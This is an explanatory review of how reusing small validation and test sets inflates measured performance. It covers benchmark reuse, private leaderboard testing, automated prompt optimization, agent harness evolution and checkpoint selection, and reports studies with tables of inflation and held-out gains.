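Individual participants sometimes overfitted. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition in particle physics with almost 2,000 participants, where the leader on the public ranking finished eighth. That team had said it was adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) lists the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private results and warns that participants can easily overfit a public ranking. Because those competitions were chosen for their large gaps, they don't contradict Roelofs and colleagues' finding that such gaps are rare.

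Overfitting is a greater risk for small tests. By 2024, the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on a single private set of 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and its organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If all the entries had been independent and had a true score of 30%, the best would have scored about 48% by luck. Real entries differ in quality and share many of their errors, so the actual inflation was probably much lower, but even a fraction of that 18-point gap could change who wins.

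### Why the effect was mild

These results surprised many researchers. The simplest of several explanations is that the test sets were large. The ImageNet set that most researchers report results on has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a sampling error of only 0.2 points. Choosing the best of 1,000 equally good and independent models would inflate its score by about 0.6 points, too little to detect next to an 11-point drop. But the size of the test sets doesn't explain why adaptive reuse didn't inflate scores more, since someone deliberately exploiting it could have a much larger effect.

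Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when the models are similar, because the errors they share add nothing to the expected inflation of the best score. They found that ImageNet models make the same predictions far more often than their accuracy alone would imply, and so do models from a large hyperparameter search. Recht and colleagues also noticed that the networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors.

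Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argued in *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse* that a test set is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. In a majority-vote attack on a yes-or-no test, the attacker can turn a low-scoring list into a high-scoring one by flipping every answer. With ten possible answers, a low score doesn't show which of the other nine is right. Random guesses are also rarely correct, so their scores vary less and reveal less. Combining the better half of 400 random lists on 1,000 questions gives a score 14 points above chance on a yes-or-no test, but only about 7 points above with ten possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved that the worst possible inflation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of possible answers, as long as the number of submissions isn't too large.

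As the remaining explanation, Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers informally follow the Ladder by reacting mainly to clear improvements. Allouah and Duchi doubt that this protects benchmarks with many separate scores.

Recht and colleagues wrote that their experiments gave little reason to prefer one explanation over another. The Kaggle results are evidence against relying too much on the number of classes as an explanation. Forty of the 120 competitions used AUC, a measure normally used when there are only two classes, and Roelofs and colleagues found similar results there. Kaggle also shows participants the public score of every submission, so the platform doesn't enforce anything like the Ladder, although participants may still ignore small changes in their scores. Similarity between models is easier to test, because a researcher can run a hyperparameter search and measure the inflation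 directly.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran this experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They note that the practice is common in published code. For example, the official ImageNet sample code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the images researchers treat as the test set.

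They trained eight models on each of five benchmarks. CIFAR-10 was one, and another was MNIST-1D, a small artificial test based on handwritten digits. The others were language tasks with two possible answers: whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each model and benchmark, they carried out 30 runs as follows:

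1. Randomly divide the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Draw 30 random hyperparameter settings and train the model with each.
3. Choose the setting with the best validation score, and separately the one with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two chosen models.

This required training 36,000 models. The validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same pool, so selecting a model on either set gives equally good models on average. The model chosen on the validation set has an unbiased test score. The average gap in step 4 is therefore the expected inflation from tuning on the test set.

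The table gives the average gap across the eight models on each benchmark. The fourth column shows what the formula for equally good, independent candidates predicts for 30 settings.

| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gap | Prediction for 30 equally good, independent settings | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.12 points | 0.47 points | 48% |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points | 20% |
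| MRPC | about 750 | 1.3 points | 2.7 points | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 1.1 points | 3.7 points | 41% |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.8 points | 4.2 points | 26% |

The measured inflation is between about a quarter and a half of the predicted amount. When there was no gap, both methods had nearly always chosen the same setting. A random search includes many poor settings, so only a few are competitive, and those probably share many of their errors. Fregonara and colleagues connect this with Mania and colleagues' explanation. The other two explanations cannot account for the shortfall, because the search did not use earlier scores and three of the tasks had only two classes.

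Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images from Recht and colleagues. Models tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16% and those tuned on the test set averaged 86.12%, so tuning on the test set no longer gave an advantage. Choosing settings on the new images themselves raised the average to 86.55%. That advantage of about 0.4 points is roughly 3.5 times the 0.12-point gap on the original test set. Sampling error is also about 3.4 times as large on the new images, because there are fewer of them and accuracy is lower.

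### Is the inflation small enough to ignore?

Fregonara and colleagues found a statistically significant gap for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Significance means little here, because the setting with the best test score can never score lower on the test set than the one chosen on the validation set. To judge the size of the gap, they compared its average with the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test score over the 30 runs. The average gap was smaller in 20 of the 24 combinations on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, and in 15 of the 16 on RTE and CoLA.

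A gap no larger than the run-to-run variation can still matter. On MRPC, the run-to-run standard deviation is about 1.3 points, which is what sampling error alone produces on 750 examples, so a gap of similar size is a bias of about one standard error. A 95% confidence interval around such a score would contain the true score only about 83% of the time, assuming the spread of errors stays the same. Averaging over many runs would reduce the random variation but not the bias.

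Tuning on the test set had little effect on rankings. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model this way, the order by average score stayed the same on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On each of MRPC and CoLA, two adjacent models swapped places, but their scores were too close to tell them apart. The top model never changed. However, these rankings use averages over 30 runs. A typical developer has one run per model, so their ranking would be much noisier with either method.

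The order holds because every model gets a similar boost. If only one developer tunes on the test set, the order can change. On MRPC, the second-best model averages 85.96% with validation tuning and 87.13% with test tuning, which would put it ahead of the best model's 86.23% with validation tuning. In five of the seven pairs of adjacently ranked models on MRPC, the weaker model would overtake the stronger one if only the weaker one were tuned on the test set. On CIFAR-10, which has a much larger test set, this would happen in one of seven pairs.

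Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be able to tune on the test set openly, without it being treated as misconduct. Readers could then allow for the inflated scores, but comparisons would be fair only if everyone tuned to a similar extent.

The experiment also tests a mild form of reuse. Random search draws each setting without using earlier scores, so it selects among settings but doesn't adapt between rounds. A search that used earlier scores could inflate the results more. Each gap also comes from a single search, whereas many research groups base their choices on a public benchmark over years.

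Thirty settings is a small number for an automated search. Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 settings for one MNIST-1D model, and the two methods still chose the same setting about half the time. But the researchers also increased the test set from about 736 examples to 10,000. A larger test set should make the methods agree more often, which could offset the extra disagreement expected from more settings, so the check doesn't isolate the effect of adding settings.

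They also didn't examine test sets as small as those in many safety evaluations. With 100 examples and a true score of 84%, inflation would be about 2 to 3.5 points if it were still a quarter to a half of what the formula predicts. That fraction may well be higher on such small sets, because sampling error would more easily hide the real differences between settings.

### Fresh questions for language models

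Language models make overfitting harder to study because their training data may contain the test questions. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, has been public since 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. They checked that the two sets were similar in human solve rates, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but many of the strongest ones showed little or no drop.

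GSM1k mainly provides evidence about contamination, although it looks similar to the study by Recht and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops, as they would if they had memorized some of the problems. Choosing a checkpoint by its GSM8K score could inflate that score but wouldn't teach the model the problems' wording. The relationship between this likelihood and the drops was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so selection or differences in difficulty may also have contributed.

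Newer comparisons have the same limitation. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on math competitions soon after they took place, before the problems could enter the training data. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, an American competition. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a score of 70% on one year's problems has a standard error of more than 8 percentage points. To measure adaptive overfitting separately from contamination, researchers would need a hidden test set that developers could query many times and another from the same source that they could not query.

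### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The clearest evidence of selection in language-model rankings comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask their own questions, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator calculates ratings from the votes, much as chess organizations do from games. Users keep asking new questions, so developers can't memorize a fixed test set, but a developer who enters several models can still choose the one with the highest rating, which may be partly due to luck.

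In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies tested several variants privately and published only the one they chose. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings about 17 points apart. A developer who could withdraw the lower rating would have gained those points without improving the model.

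As a rough estimate, if a variant receives 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents with known ratings, the standard error of its rating is about 6 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then have a rating about 13 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning about 52% of votes against an equal. This small advantage could matter among closely ranked models. Real variants also differ in quality, so a developer who tests many will usually find one that users prefer, and part of the gain is therefore a real improvement, at least for the people who vote on the site.

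Singh and colleagues also argued that large companies had better access to Arena data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test. Access to this data is a separate advantage from private testing, because it lets developers adapt their models to the kinds of questions Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues proposed a public limit on the number of private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores.

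LMArena, the operator, replied that private testing was open to all developers and that it wasn't unfair for some companies to submit more variants than others. It said it left unreleased models off the ranking because the public couldn't use them. It also objected that Singh and colleagues' simulations ignored real differences between variants, and that their training experiment used an automated test judged by a language model instead of votes from Arena users.

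These objections affect estimates of how large the advantage was, but equal access doesn't remove selection bias. A company that tests 27 variants still gets more chances at a lucky rating than one that tests a single model. Votes cast after the release would correct the winner's rating if the operator counted only those votes. If it also kept the earlier votes, the inflation would shrink gradually as new ones came in.

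## What happens when software searches against a small set?

Developers can use a program to improve a prompt. The program proposes a change, scores the new version on a small validation set, keeps it if it scores higher than the current version (the incumbent), and repeats. Self-improving agents use the same loop to change their own instructions, tools or code.

GEPA, the prompt optimizer mentioned earlier, keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single incumbent. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes its steps:

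1. Pick a prompt from among those that do best on at least some of the validation tasks.
2. Run it on a few training tasks.
3. Have a language model read the full record of those runs and write a revised prompt.
4. Score the revised prompt on the same few tasks and, if it does better there, on the whole validation set.
5. Add it to the pool.

GEPA returns the prompt with the best score on the whole validation set. SkillOpt, which edits an agent's written instructions, accepts an edit only if its validation score is higher than the best so far.

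Researchers selected models against the same 50,000 ImageNet images for years and hardly overfitted. Prompt optimizers usually use 20 to 100 validation examples, and *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) ran GEPA with 24. For a true score of 70%, the standard error is 9.4 points on 24 examples, compared with 0.2 on ImageNet. Software also tries many more candidates per example. In experiments by Hu and Tang, some loops scored up to 80 prompts on 16 examples. A keep-if-better rule also accepts a prompt for a single extra correct answer, an improvement a person might ignore.

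### Measured gains and held-out gains

Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, rewrite their own instructions for three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types. In Banking77, it matches bank customers' messages to 77 purposes. GSM8K is the set of math problems described earlier. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. Each run scored these versions on the same 16, 64 or 256 validation examples in every generation. Hu and Tang also scored the final instruction on 600 examples that the run never used.

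They pre-registered the main study's design and hypotheses before the first of its 336 runs, but finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 runs were done. In their exploratory runs, the mistakes used as feedback for the model came from the validation set, so a larger set also made the feedback more varied. The main study fixed this by taking the mistakes from a separate pool. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

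| Model and task | Inflation, 16 examples | Inflation, 256 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was inflated by 13 to 20 points with 16 examples and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The difference was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 examples, the validation score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so a developer who looked only at the loop's log would have replaced the prompt "Classify the customer message." with one that was no better.

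A larger validation set also led to better prompts on TREC, but not clearly on GSM8K, where the difference of 1.6 points was well within the margin of error. More examples help only if the model proposes prompts that are better than the current one. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every new version on held-out examples, at least 75% of the first rewrites on TREC beat the one-sentence instruction. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task.

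Developers usually start with something better than a single sentence, so Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction from one of its earlier runs. With 16 examples, the loops' measured gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 examples, the measured gains averaged 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the other half, so this evidence is weaker than that from the pre-registered study.

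### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tested three rules stricter than keep-if-better, which may accept too many lucky changes. One was a paired significance test (McNemar's test) at the 5% level. With 16 examples, it accepted only three changes in 32 runs. On TREC, its final held-out gain was 7.4 points lower than that of keep-if-better for the smaller model and 12.3 points lower for the larger one. PACE, an acceptance test designed for self-improving agents, is even stricter. It requires at least eight more wins than losses, which 16 examples rarely provide.

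Another rule picked the best version on half of the validation set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. Over whole runs with 16 examples, it ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better (standard error 1.2). The third rule set its threshold using the average and spread of rewrите effects, both estimated in a pilot study. It ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better (standard error 1.1). Neither difference was statistically significant, but neither rule showed any sign of a benefit.

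The pilot-based rule had looked promising when Hu and Tang tested decisions one at a time, with fresh examples for each. With 16 examples, it beat keep-if-better by about 0.8 points per decision, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of cases instead of 44%. In a whole run, though, the loop reuses the same examples, which may already make keep-if-better stricter than it looks.

### Lock-in

Suppose the incumbent has a true score of 70% but got 13 of the 16 validation examples right, partly by luck. A rewrite with a true score of 75% needs at least 14 correct answers to replace it. If the two prompts' errors are independent, this happens about 20% of the time. If the incumbent had scored 11, close to its true score, the rewrite would need only 12 and would succeed about 63% of the time. This is the lock-in effect described earlier, and it also blocks bad changes. A rewrite with a true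 score of 65% would replace the lucky incumbent about 5% of the time, compared with 29% if the incumbent had scored 11.

Hu and Tang's main evidence for lock-in is the gap between the measured and true gains of accepted changes. With 16 examples, changes accepted in the first generation looked an average of 9.1 points better than they were, almost exactly as the winner's-curse model predicted. Changes accepted later, against an incumbent that had already won on the same examples, looked 5.2 points better than they were, while the model predicts 9.7 points for such changes on fresh examples. This shortfall would be expected if the incumbent's lucky score counted against each new version. The pattern was the same with 64 and 256 examples, though the differences were smaller.

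It is less clear that lock-in harms the developer. In the last ten generations of runs with 256 validation examples, only 1.7% of rewrites beat the incumbent on the validation set, while 16% beat it on the held-out set. But nearly all of the apparent improvements that the loop missed were smaller than 1.8 points, which is too small to confirm with 600 examples, so many may not have been real.

Hu and Tang also tried removing lock-in by drawing 64 new validation examples each generation. On TREC, the loops then accepted twice as many changes, and 39% were harmful, compared with 25% when the examples stayed the same. The final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Lock-in may therefore have done more good than harm here, but this was a single setting with three runs, and the loops with new examples also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Hu and Tang do not claim to have shown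 that lock-in caused any of these patterns, and do not model how it develops over a run.

### A larger set or a longer search

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the prompts. They gave it 16 validation examples from TREC and a budget of 1,000 scoring calls, each scoring one prompt on one example. Averaged over five runs, the returned prompt scored 38.8 points higher than the starting prompt on the validation set, or about six more correct answers out of 16. On the 600 held-out examples, the gain was 19.2 points, or about three more correct answers per 16.

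The measured gain was therefore 19.6 points too high. Of that error, 14.1 points came from the returned prompt's inflated score and 5.5 from the starting prompt, which happened to score below its held-out accuracy on these small sets. With 256 validation examples, the measured gain was 15.9 points and the held-out gain was 18.9, so the measured gain was 3 points too low.

Surprisingly, the held-out gains were almost the same. Scoring a prompt on the whole validation set takes 16 calls with the small set and 256 with the large one, so the small set allows a much longer search for the same number of calls. The table shows the results on TREC after 2,250 calls.

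| Validation examples | Prompts in the pool | Gain on the validation set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91 | 45.0 points | 18.5 points |
| 64 | 32 | 26.6 points | 20.4 points |
| 256 | 9 | 17.0 points | 19.0 points |

The longer search probably found better prompts, but 16 validation examples weren't enough to identify them. After 1,000 calls, Hu and Tang scored up to 12 prompts from each run on the held-out set. The best of these scored 4.9 points higher than the prompt GEPA returned when the validation set had 16 examples, but only 0.2 points higher when it had 256. The 4.9-point figure is rough because they checked only about a quarter of the pool, and choosing the best prompt by its held-out score also introduces some winner's curse.

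The budgets were equal only in the number of scoring calls. In the first 1,000 of these, GEPA called the larger model to write a new prompt about 40 times with 16 validation examples and three to five times with 256. If writing prompts costs much more than scoring them, the small set loses some of its advantage.

A long search from a good starting point can also produce large false gains. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from a prompt it had returned in an earlier run, scores on the 16-example validation sets rose by another 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but held-out scores rose by only 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

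MIPROv2, another optimizer, proposes a fixed list of prompts and then searches for the best one. In Hu and Tang's tests, it proposed 16 prompts and ran 24 trials, each on the whole validation set. A smaller set therefore makes the choice noisier without adding prompts. On TREC, the held-out gain was 5.8 points with 16 examples and 11.4 with 256, and the larger set did better in all five pairs of runs. It also needed 16 times as many scoring calls. On Banking77, the prompts chosen on 16 examples scored 5 points higher than the starting prompt on those examples but 1.6 points lower on the held-out set. In three of the ten runs with 16 examples, six to nine prompts tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

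These results don't cast doubt on the gains reported in *GEPA* (2025), because those were measured on separate test sets. The paper also plots the gap between the final test score and the best validation score. The risk is for users who treat the validation score in the optimizer's log as the result.

### Checking the gain on 64 other examples

A developer can check a loop's progress with few evaluations by scoring the starting prompt and the current one on examples that the loop never uses for selection. Hu and Tang tested this with 64 such examples. Scoring both prompts takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 validation examples uses to score its candidates.

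In 151 runs with 16 validation examples, the gain logged by the loop was 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error (the root mean square) of 15.5 points. The audit set removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. That is almost as large as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points, so a single audit often can't show whether the prompt has improved. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred examples. For loops with 256 validation examples, the log was more accurate than the audit, with a typical error of 4.7 points compared with the audit's 6.7.

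Hu and Tang also tried correcting the log without extra examples, by shrinking each accepted gain. This removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points, because shrinkage removed too much on some tasks and too little on others. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate reporting method, SIREN, which also needs examples kept apart from the search.

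### Agents that do machine-learning research

Hu and Tang tested only prompts, on tasks with short answers that a program can check. Agents that write and train whole models run a similar loop. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes it as a long series of queries to one validation set, in which the agent uses each result to decide what to try next.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied such agents on MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions. The best agent they built won a medal 47.7% of the time on an easier subset. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. This probably overstates what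 better validation could achieve, since a submission chosen by its test score may have won partly by luck.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked for the cause. When agents scored their own solutions on validation splits they had made, longer searches stopped helping. The average solution would have beaten about 57% of the human competitors after 24 hours and 56% after 72. When a separate program scored the solutions on a fixed set of examples whose labels the agents couldn't see, the figures were 72% and 76%. Choosing the final solution by its score on the examples used throughout the search worked about as well as choosing it by its score on examples the search hadn't used.

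They conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than overfitting to the validation data, caused the earlier decline. This is still selection bias, because a solution scored on its own random split can win by getting an easy one. That kind of luck cancels out when all candidates answer the same questions. However, there is little sign of adaptive overfitting to the fixed set. A tenth of the labeled data from a Kaggle competition is usually far more than 16 examples, which may explain the difference from Hu and Tang's results. The new procedure also prevented agents from reporting false scores caused by bugs in their own code, so less noise was not the only reason for the improvement.

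### Agents that rewrite their own tools

A harness is the software around a language model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents improve their own harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 computer tasks. When they measured performance on the same tasks the agents had searched on, the average success rate across three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. They then divided the tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for testing. On the test tasks, the average stayed at 63.2%.

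Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting, but the evidence is weak. The improvement on the search tasks was only about 2 points, and one test task changes the score by about 3. The result could reflect overfitting or a real gain too small to detect with 34 tasks. The agents may also have had better harnesses that weren't chosen, because with 10 tasks for choosing, one success moves a harness's score by 10 points.

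Wang and colleagues had more success with a different method, in which the agent adapts its harness to one task at a time. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 on average when it could revise its harness as it played, compared with 43.3 with a fixed harness. This search is meant to fit the harness closely to one game, and the agent was scored on that same game, so the gains don't show that the revised harnesses would help with other games.

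### Changes in a model that hasn't changed

A model can appear to improve even without any search. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on their own answers, and ran an untrained copy through the same tests for comparison. Two runs of the untrained model on 200 math problems gave different results on 15, so it seemed to have learned to solve six and forgotten how to solve nine. Most of the changes came from how the server processes several requests at once, which can alter an answer even when the model doesn't choose its words at random.

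A keep-if-better loop would keep some rewrites that scored higher only because of this noise. If 7.5% of answers change at random, equally often for better and for worse, a rewrite with no real effect would outscore the current version on 16 examples about 30% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also found a selection effect among problems. They took 25 competition problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts and gave it another 128 attempts at each. It solved seven of them, once each. Someone who had trained the model between the two rounds could have mistaken these successes for new abilities, but the problems were on the list only because the model had no lucky success in the first round. A safety test with too few examples also wrongly suggested that self-training had lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 10 points.

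## Can a small validation set pick the best checkpoint?

The prompts in Hu and Tang's experiments sometimes differed by 20 points or more in true score. Checkpoints from one training run usually differ much less, because each is a slightly altered copy of the one before. Developers routinely choose among them, often with a validation set too small to detect the differences.

### Why neighboring checkpoints are hard to rank

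Suppose checkpoints 7 and 8 of the medical model have true scores of 74% and 73.5%, and on 6% of questions only one of them is right. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, roughly five times the 0.5-point gap. The developer would pick the better checkpoint about 58% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take about 6,500 questions.

Neighboring checkpoints share most of their errors, which makes the comparison more precise, but as checkpoints get closer together, the gap between their scores shrinks faster than the noise. If two checkpoints were half as far apart, with a gap of 0.25 points and disagreement on 3% of questions, the standard error would fall only to 1.7 points, and the developer would need about 13,000 questions for the same reliability.

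Picking checkpoint 8 instead of checkpoint 7 gives users a model that scores only half a point lower. The risk grows when a run has ten or thirty checkpoints, because a clearly weaker one may happen to do well on the 100 questions.

### Three sources of variation

A model's score also fluctuates during training for reasons unrelated to the choice of questions. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports fluctuations in overall task scores and in answers to individual examples. Each training step adjusts the weights to fit a small batch of data, so checkpoint 8 may really be slightly worse than both 7 and 9. A larger validation set would measure this dip more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

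Whether the dip counts as noise depends on the decision. A developer choosing a checkpoint to release wants to find real dips and peaks. But if a developer is comparing two training recipes by their last checkpoints, a run that happens to end on a dip makes the comparison misleading, no matter how many questions the test has.

Repeating the whole run with a different random seed also changes the score. In Verma's reinforcement-learning experiments, the standard deviation between runs was about 5 points. He calculates that detecting a 5-point improvement with 80% power would take 16 runs of each recipe, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 99.

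| Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Which questions are in the set | More questions |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints | Averaging over several checkpoints |
| Differences between training runs | More runs |

Heineman and colleagues compared these last two sources. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with the data in a different order. Benchmarks that were noisy across starting weights or data orders were also noisy across the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore get a rough idea of how noisy a benchmark is without paying for extra runs. Their two measures are:

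noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last checkpoints / average score

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with similar amounts of computing

Noise measured this way still includes sampling error. The 1.7-point range on ARC Challenge mentioned earlier corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across the 30 checkpoints. The test has about 1,200 questions, so sampling error alone could produce this range among equally good checkpoints if each pair disagreed on 4% of the questions.

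On AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. Even if any two checkpoints disagreed on half the questions, sampling error would contribute less than 0.3 points, assuming the questions are independent. Most of the fluctuation therefore probably came from real differences between the checkpoints. A subset of 300 questions from another test, ARC Easy, was less noisy than all of AutoBencher.

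### Averaging scores and choosing better benchmarks

Heineman and colleagues tried to reduce this noise by averaging each model's scores over its last five checkpoints. They applied this to choosing training data for a large model, which researchers often do by training small models on several datasets and ranking them. They measured success by decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank the same way.

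Averaging raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when models were ranked by their average score over 30 benchmarks. On individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than two points, and on several it fell slightly. Averaging makes comparisons between training runs somewhat fairer, but a developer can't use it to choose which checkpoint to release.

Changing what the benchmark measures helped more. They calculated bits per byte instead of counting correct answers. Bits per byte measures how improbable the correct answer's text is under the model, adjusted for length. It can show gradual progress before a model gets any answers right. When they used models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion, decision accuracy rose from 46% to 77% on GSM8K and from 51% to 90% on another set of math problems.

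They also studied MMLU, a broad exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. Using only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full exam. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with many labeling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven would overlap by chance.

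### Sixty fine-tuning runs

Chang and colleagues tested checkpoint selection directly. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 2,700 worked math solutions and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end. Each run gave them 10, 11 or 31 candidates. They compared three ways of choosing one:

- **Generated accuracy:** choose the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly.
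- **Agreement:** find the most common answer to each question among the run's checkpoints, and choose the checkpoint that gives these answers most often. This needs no answer key.
- **Validation loss:** choose the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference solutions.

They applied each rule to between 32 and about 310 validation examples, averaging over 200 random orderings. They then scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions, 1,319 for GSM8K and 500 for MATH, a harder set. The table shows the average difference from keeping the last checkpoint, across 60 runs in 19 configurations.

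| Selection rule | 32 examples | About 310 examples | 95% interval with about 310 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | −0.31 points | +0.01 points | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Agreement | −0.14 points | +0.15 points | −0.08 to +0.37 |
| Validation loss | −0.75 points | −0.70 points | −1.37 to −0.09 |

Choosing the checkpoint by generated accuracy improved results by only 0.32 points more when the validation set had almost ten times as many examples (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56). With the larger set, this rule beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points but only matched keeping the last checkpoint. Its average gain over the last checkpoint was positive in 9 configurations and negative in 10. The extra examples may mainly have prevented bad choices that the developer could have avoided by keeping the last checkpoint.

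More validation examples barely improved the choice of checkpoint by validation loss, so sampling error wasn't the main problem. Overconfidence may explain the poor choices. Most runs went through the training data about three times, and a model that learns to assign too much probability to familiar wording can assign less to a new reference solution even as it gets more final answers right. Chang and colleagues didn't test for a cause.

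This result is consistent with the success of bits per byte, which is also a kind of loss. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte to compare datasets, often with models too small to solve the problems. Chang and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same run, where growing overconfidence could bias the loss toward earlier ones.

The math analysis reused existing runs, so Chang and colleagues repeated the test on commonsense questions with a protocol they fixed before training. They trained 12 new models in four configurations, with up to 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. When the validation set grew from 32 to 1,024 questions, checkpoints selected on generated accuracy improved by 0.87 points and those selected on agreement improved by 0.27. Both selection rules beat validation loss by just over a point.

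With 1,024 questions, neither choosing by generated accuracy nor choosing by agreement clearly beat taking the last checkpoint. The gain was 0.09 points for generated accuracy (−0.06 to +0.22) and 0.12 for agreement (−0.03 to +0.28). These intervals suggest that even this many questions helped very little here, although they are rough because they are based on four configurations. By subtraction, choosing by generated accuracy on 32 questions gave a model almost 0.8 points worse than the last checkpoint.

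A further test with 1,024 GSM8K questions is less conclusive. Generated accuracy gained 0.35 points over the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.36 to +1.34, so a useful gain remains possible. In a larger group of 81 runs, choosing by agreement beat the last checkpoint on GSM8K by 0.25 points (0.03 to 0.47). But this is one of several subgroups, and singling it out because it looks best would again be selecting on the same data.

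### How much of the apparent gain was luck

Chang and colleagues also measured the inflation in 75 runs. For each run, they split the test questions into two halves, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 splits per run.

| Selection rule | Gain over the last checkpoint, half used for choosing | Gain over the last checkpoint, other half |
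|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 1.33 points | 0.05 points |
| Agreement | 0.28 points | −0.03 points |

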